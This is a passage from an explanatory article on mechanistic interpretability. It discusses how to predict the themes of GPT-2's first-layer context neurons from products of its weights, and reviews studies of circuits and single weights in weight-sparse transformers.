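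However, only about 2.4% of the weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness in the sample, and 13.6% account for 99%. Even 2.4% would be about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters. These percentages are also based on summing the effects of removing each weight separately, and removing millions together could have a different effect.

Turner and colleagues think the problem is the choice of units. Suppose the model has learned that endings of French words are usually followed by beginnings of French words. With 1,000 tokens of each kind, this one rule takes up a million entries in a token-to-token table, all of them helpful. With a single unit for "French" between the two sets of tokens, it would take 2,000.

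The addition model would look dense by the same standard. A neuron that receives a wave has a nonzero weight for almost all 113 numbers, and deleting the small weights would damage the wave. But the weights are simple to describe by the wave's frequency, amplitude and phase. Nobody has found a description that simplifies a language model in the way the Fourier transform simplifies the addition model.

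### Predicting context neurons in GPT-2's first layer

The first MLP of a deeper model has the same inputs as the MLP of a one-layer model, namely embeddings that arrive directly or are copied by one layer of attention. In GPT-2 small, products of weights can therefore predict what some first-layer neurons respond to, without a transcoder.

The method works for neurons that respond to the general context, such as religious text. Six of the 12 heads in the first layer spread their attention over roughly the last 50 tokens, with less on tokens further back. The attention that one of these heads gives to position i is

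pos_i f[x_i] / Σ_j pos_j f[x_j]

where pos_i is the share that position i would get if every token were the same, and f[x] measures how strongly token x attracts attention. The denominator averages over many tokens, so at a given position it is similar in most texts. If we replace it with a constant n, each token's contribution to a neuron with input weights w becomes a single number:

T[x] = Σ_h w W_O^h W_V^h W_E x · f_h[x]/n_h

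The sum runs over the six heads. The neuron's input from context is approximately Σ_i pos_i T[x_i], a decaying average over recent tokens. This is more accurate than holding attention at its average, because T includes each token's tendency to attract attention. The approximation leaves out only the competition between tokens. The constant n doesn't come from the weights, so measuring it requires some sample text.

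Sorting the tokens by T reveals hundreds of neurons with a recognisable theme. Neuron 300 distinguishes British from American text. The top tokens for neuron 1621 include 1917, 1918 and 1942 to 1944, which suggest the world wars, but also "Sherman", probably the American Civil War general. Neuron 1710 fires on religious texts. The approximation is mostly right about whether it is on, but the estimates at individual tokens are off by around 0.5. Part of that error may come from assuming that the current token is always "the".

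GPT-2 also has layer normalisation, which Turner and colleagues avoided. Before the first MLP, the factor that rescales the stream stays between 0.15 and 0.175, so treating it as constant causes an error of at most about 8%. This is much smaller than the 49% error that Baroni and colleagues found at the same model's final normalisation.

Normalisation before the attention layer depends on both token and position. But the token and position vectors are nearly orthogonal, so the squared length of their sum is close to the sum of their squared lengths, and the position vectors have almost the same length beyond position 100. Each token can therefore have its own fixed scale, regardless of position. The position part of the attention scores is more sensitive to normalisation, especially near the end of the context.

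### Training a model to have few weights

Another approach is to prevent superposition during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after every step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron reads from a few entries of the residual stream.

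They then looked for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could do a given task, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. They fixed everything outside the circuit at its average value. Across 20 tasks, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with a similar overall loss.

The quotation-mark circuit begins with the direct path from token embeddings to neurons. One neuron in the first MLP has positive input from both kinds of quotation mark, so it detects that a string has opened. Another has positive input from double quotes and negative input from single quotes, so its sign shows which type of quote was used. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. The circuit uses nine of the 41 connections between the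 rest of the model and the two neurons and the channels that the head uses.

The model uses a second circuit to close nested lists correctly. The circuit detects opening brackets from their token embedding and averages this signal over the context. Gao and colleagues predicted that a longer list would dilute the average and make the model fail. The model did fail on longer lists, and dense models of similar ability failed in the same way.

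However, these models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match leading models. The researchers also had difficulty scaling the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the circuits readable.

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits that looked interpretable. But the search also found a circuit of about 30 units for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue with "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. The sensible version of the task, choosing "she" or "he", took about ten units.

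Some circuits also worked differently from the model they came from. In one, a head that normally attends to the name in the sentence attended equally to every token. In others, removing the rest of the model changed what a unit responded to.

The clearest failure involved sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person named. In the sentences used for the search, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could also get the pronoun right by choosing the gender opposite to that of the second person named. Drori ran the search 100 times on one model, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits got nearly every sentence wrong when both people had the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on those sentences, so it can't have relied on that shortcut.

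Layer normalisation is part of the cause. Removing units shrinks the residual stream, and the final normalisation scales it back up, which exaggerates the effect of the few units that remain. When Drori held the scale at its original value, the circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Fixing the scale didn't fully solve the problem, because the circuits then generalised worse in one of the two models compared.

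These results are evidence against the method of finding circuits, not against sparse training. They may apply less strongly to the original circuits, because Drori set the removed units to zero, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Drori suspects that averages would have given larger but more faithful circuits.

We can avoid the search by examining one weight at a time. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed single MLP weights and recorded where the model's predictions changed in a body of text. They then had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking". To test the rule on new text, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, then only where it didn't. If the rule is good, the first restoration should recover at least 75%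 of the weight's effect and the second at most 25%.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse model of Gao and colleagues | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps, and the share of weights with a short rule that passed the test rises to about a quarter among those with the largest effects. Such a rule gives only the contexts in which a weight matters, not what the weight computes there. Even in the best of the four models, 85% of the nonzero weights had no short rule that passed.
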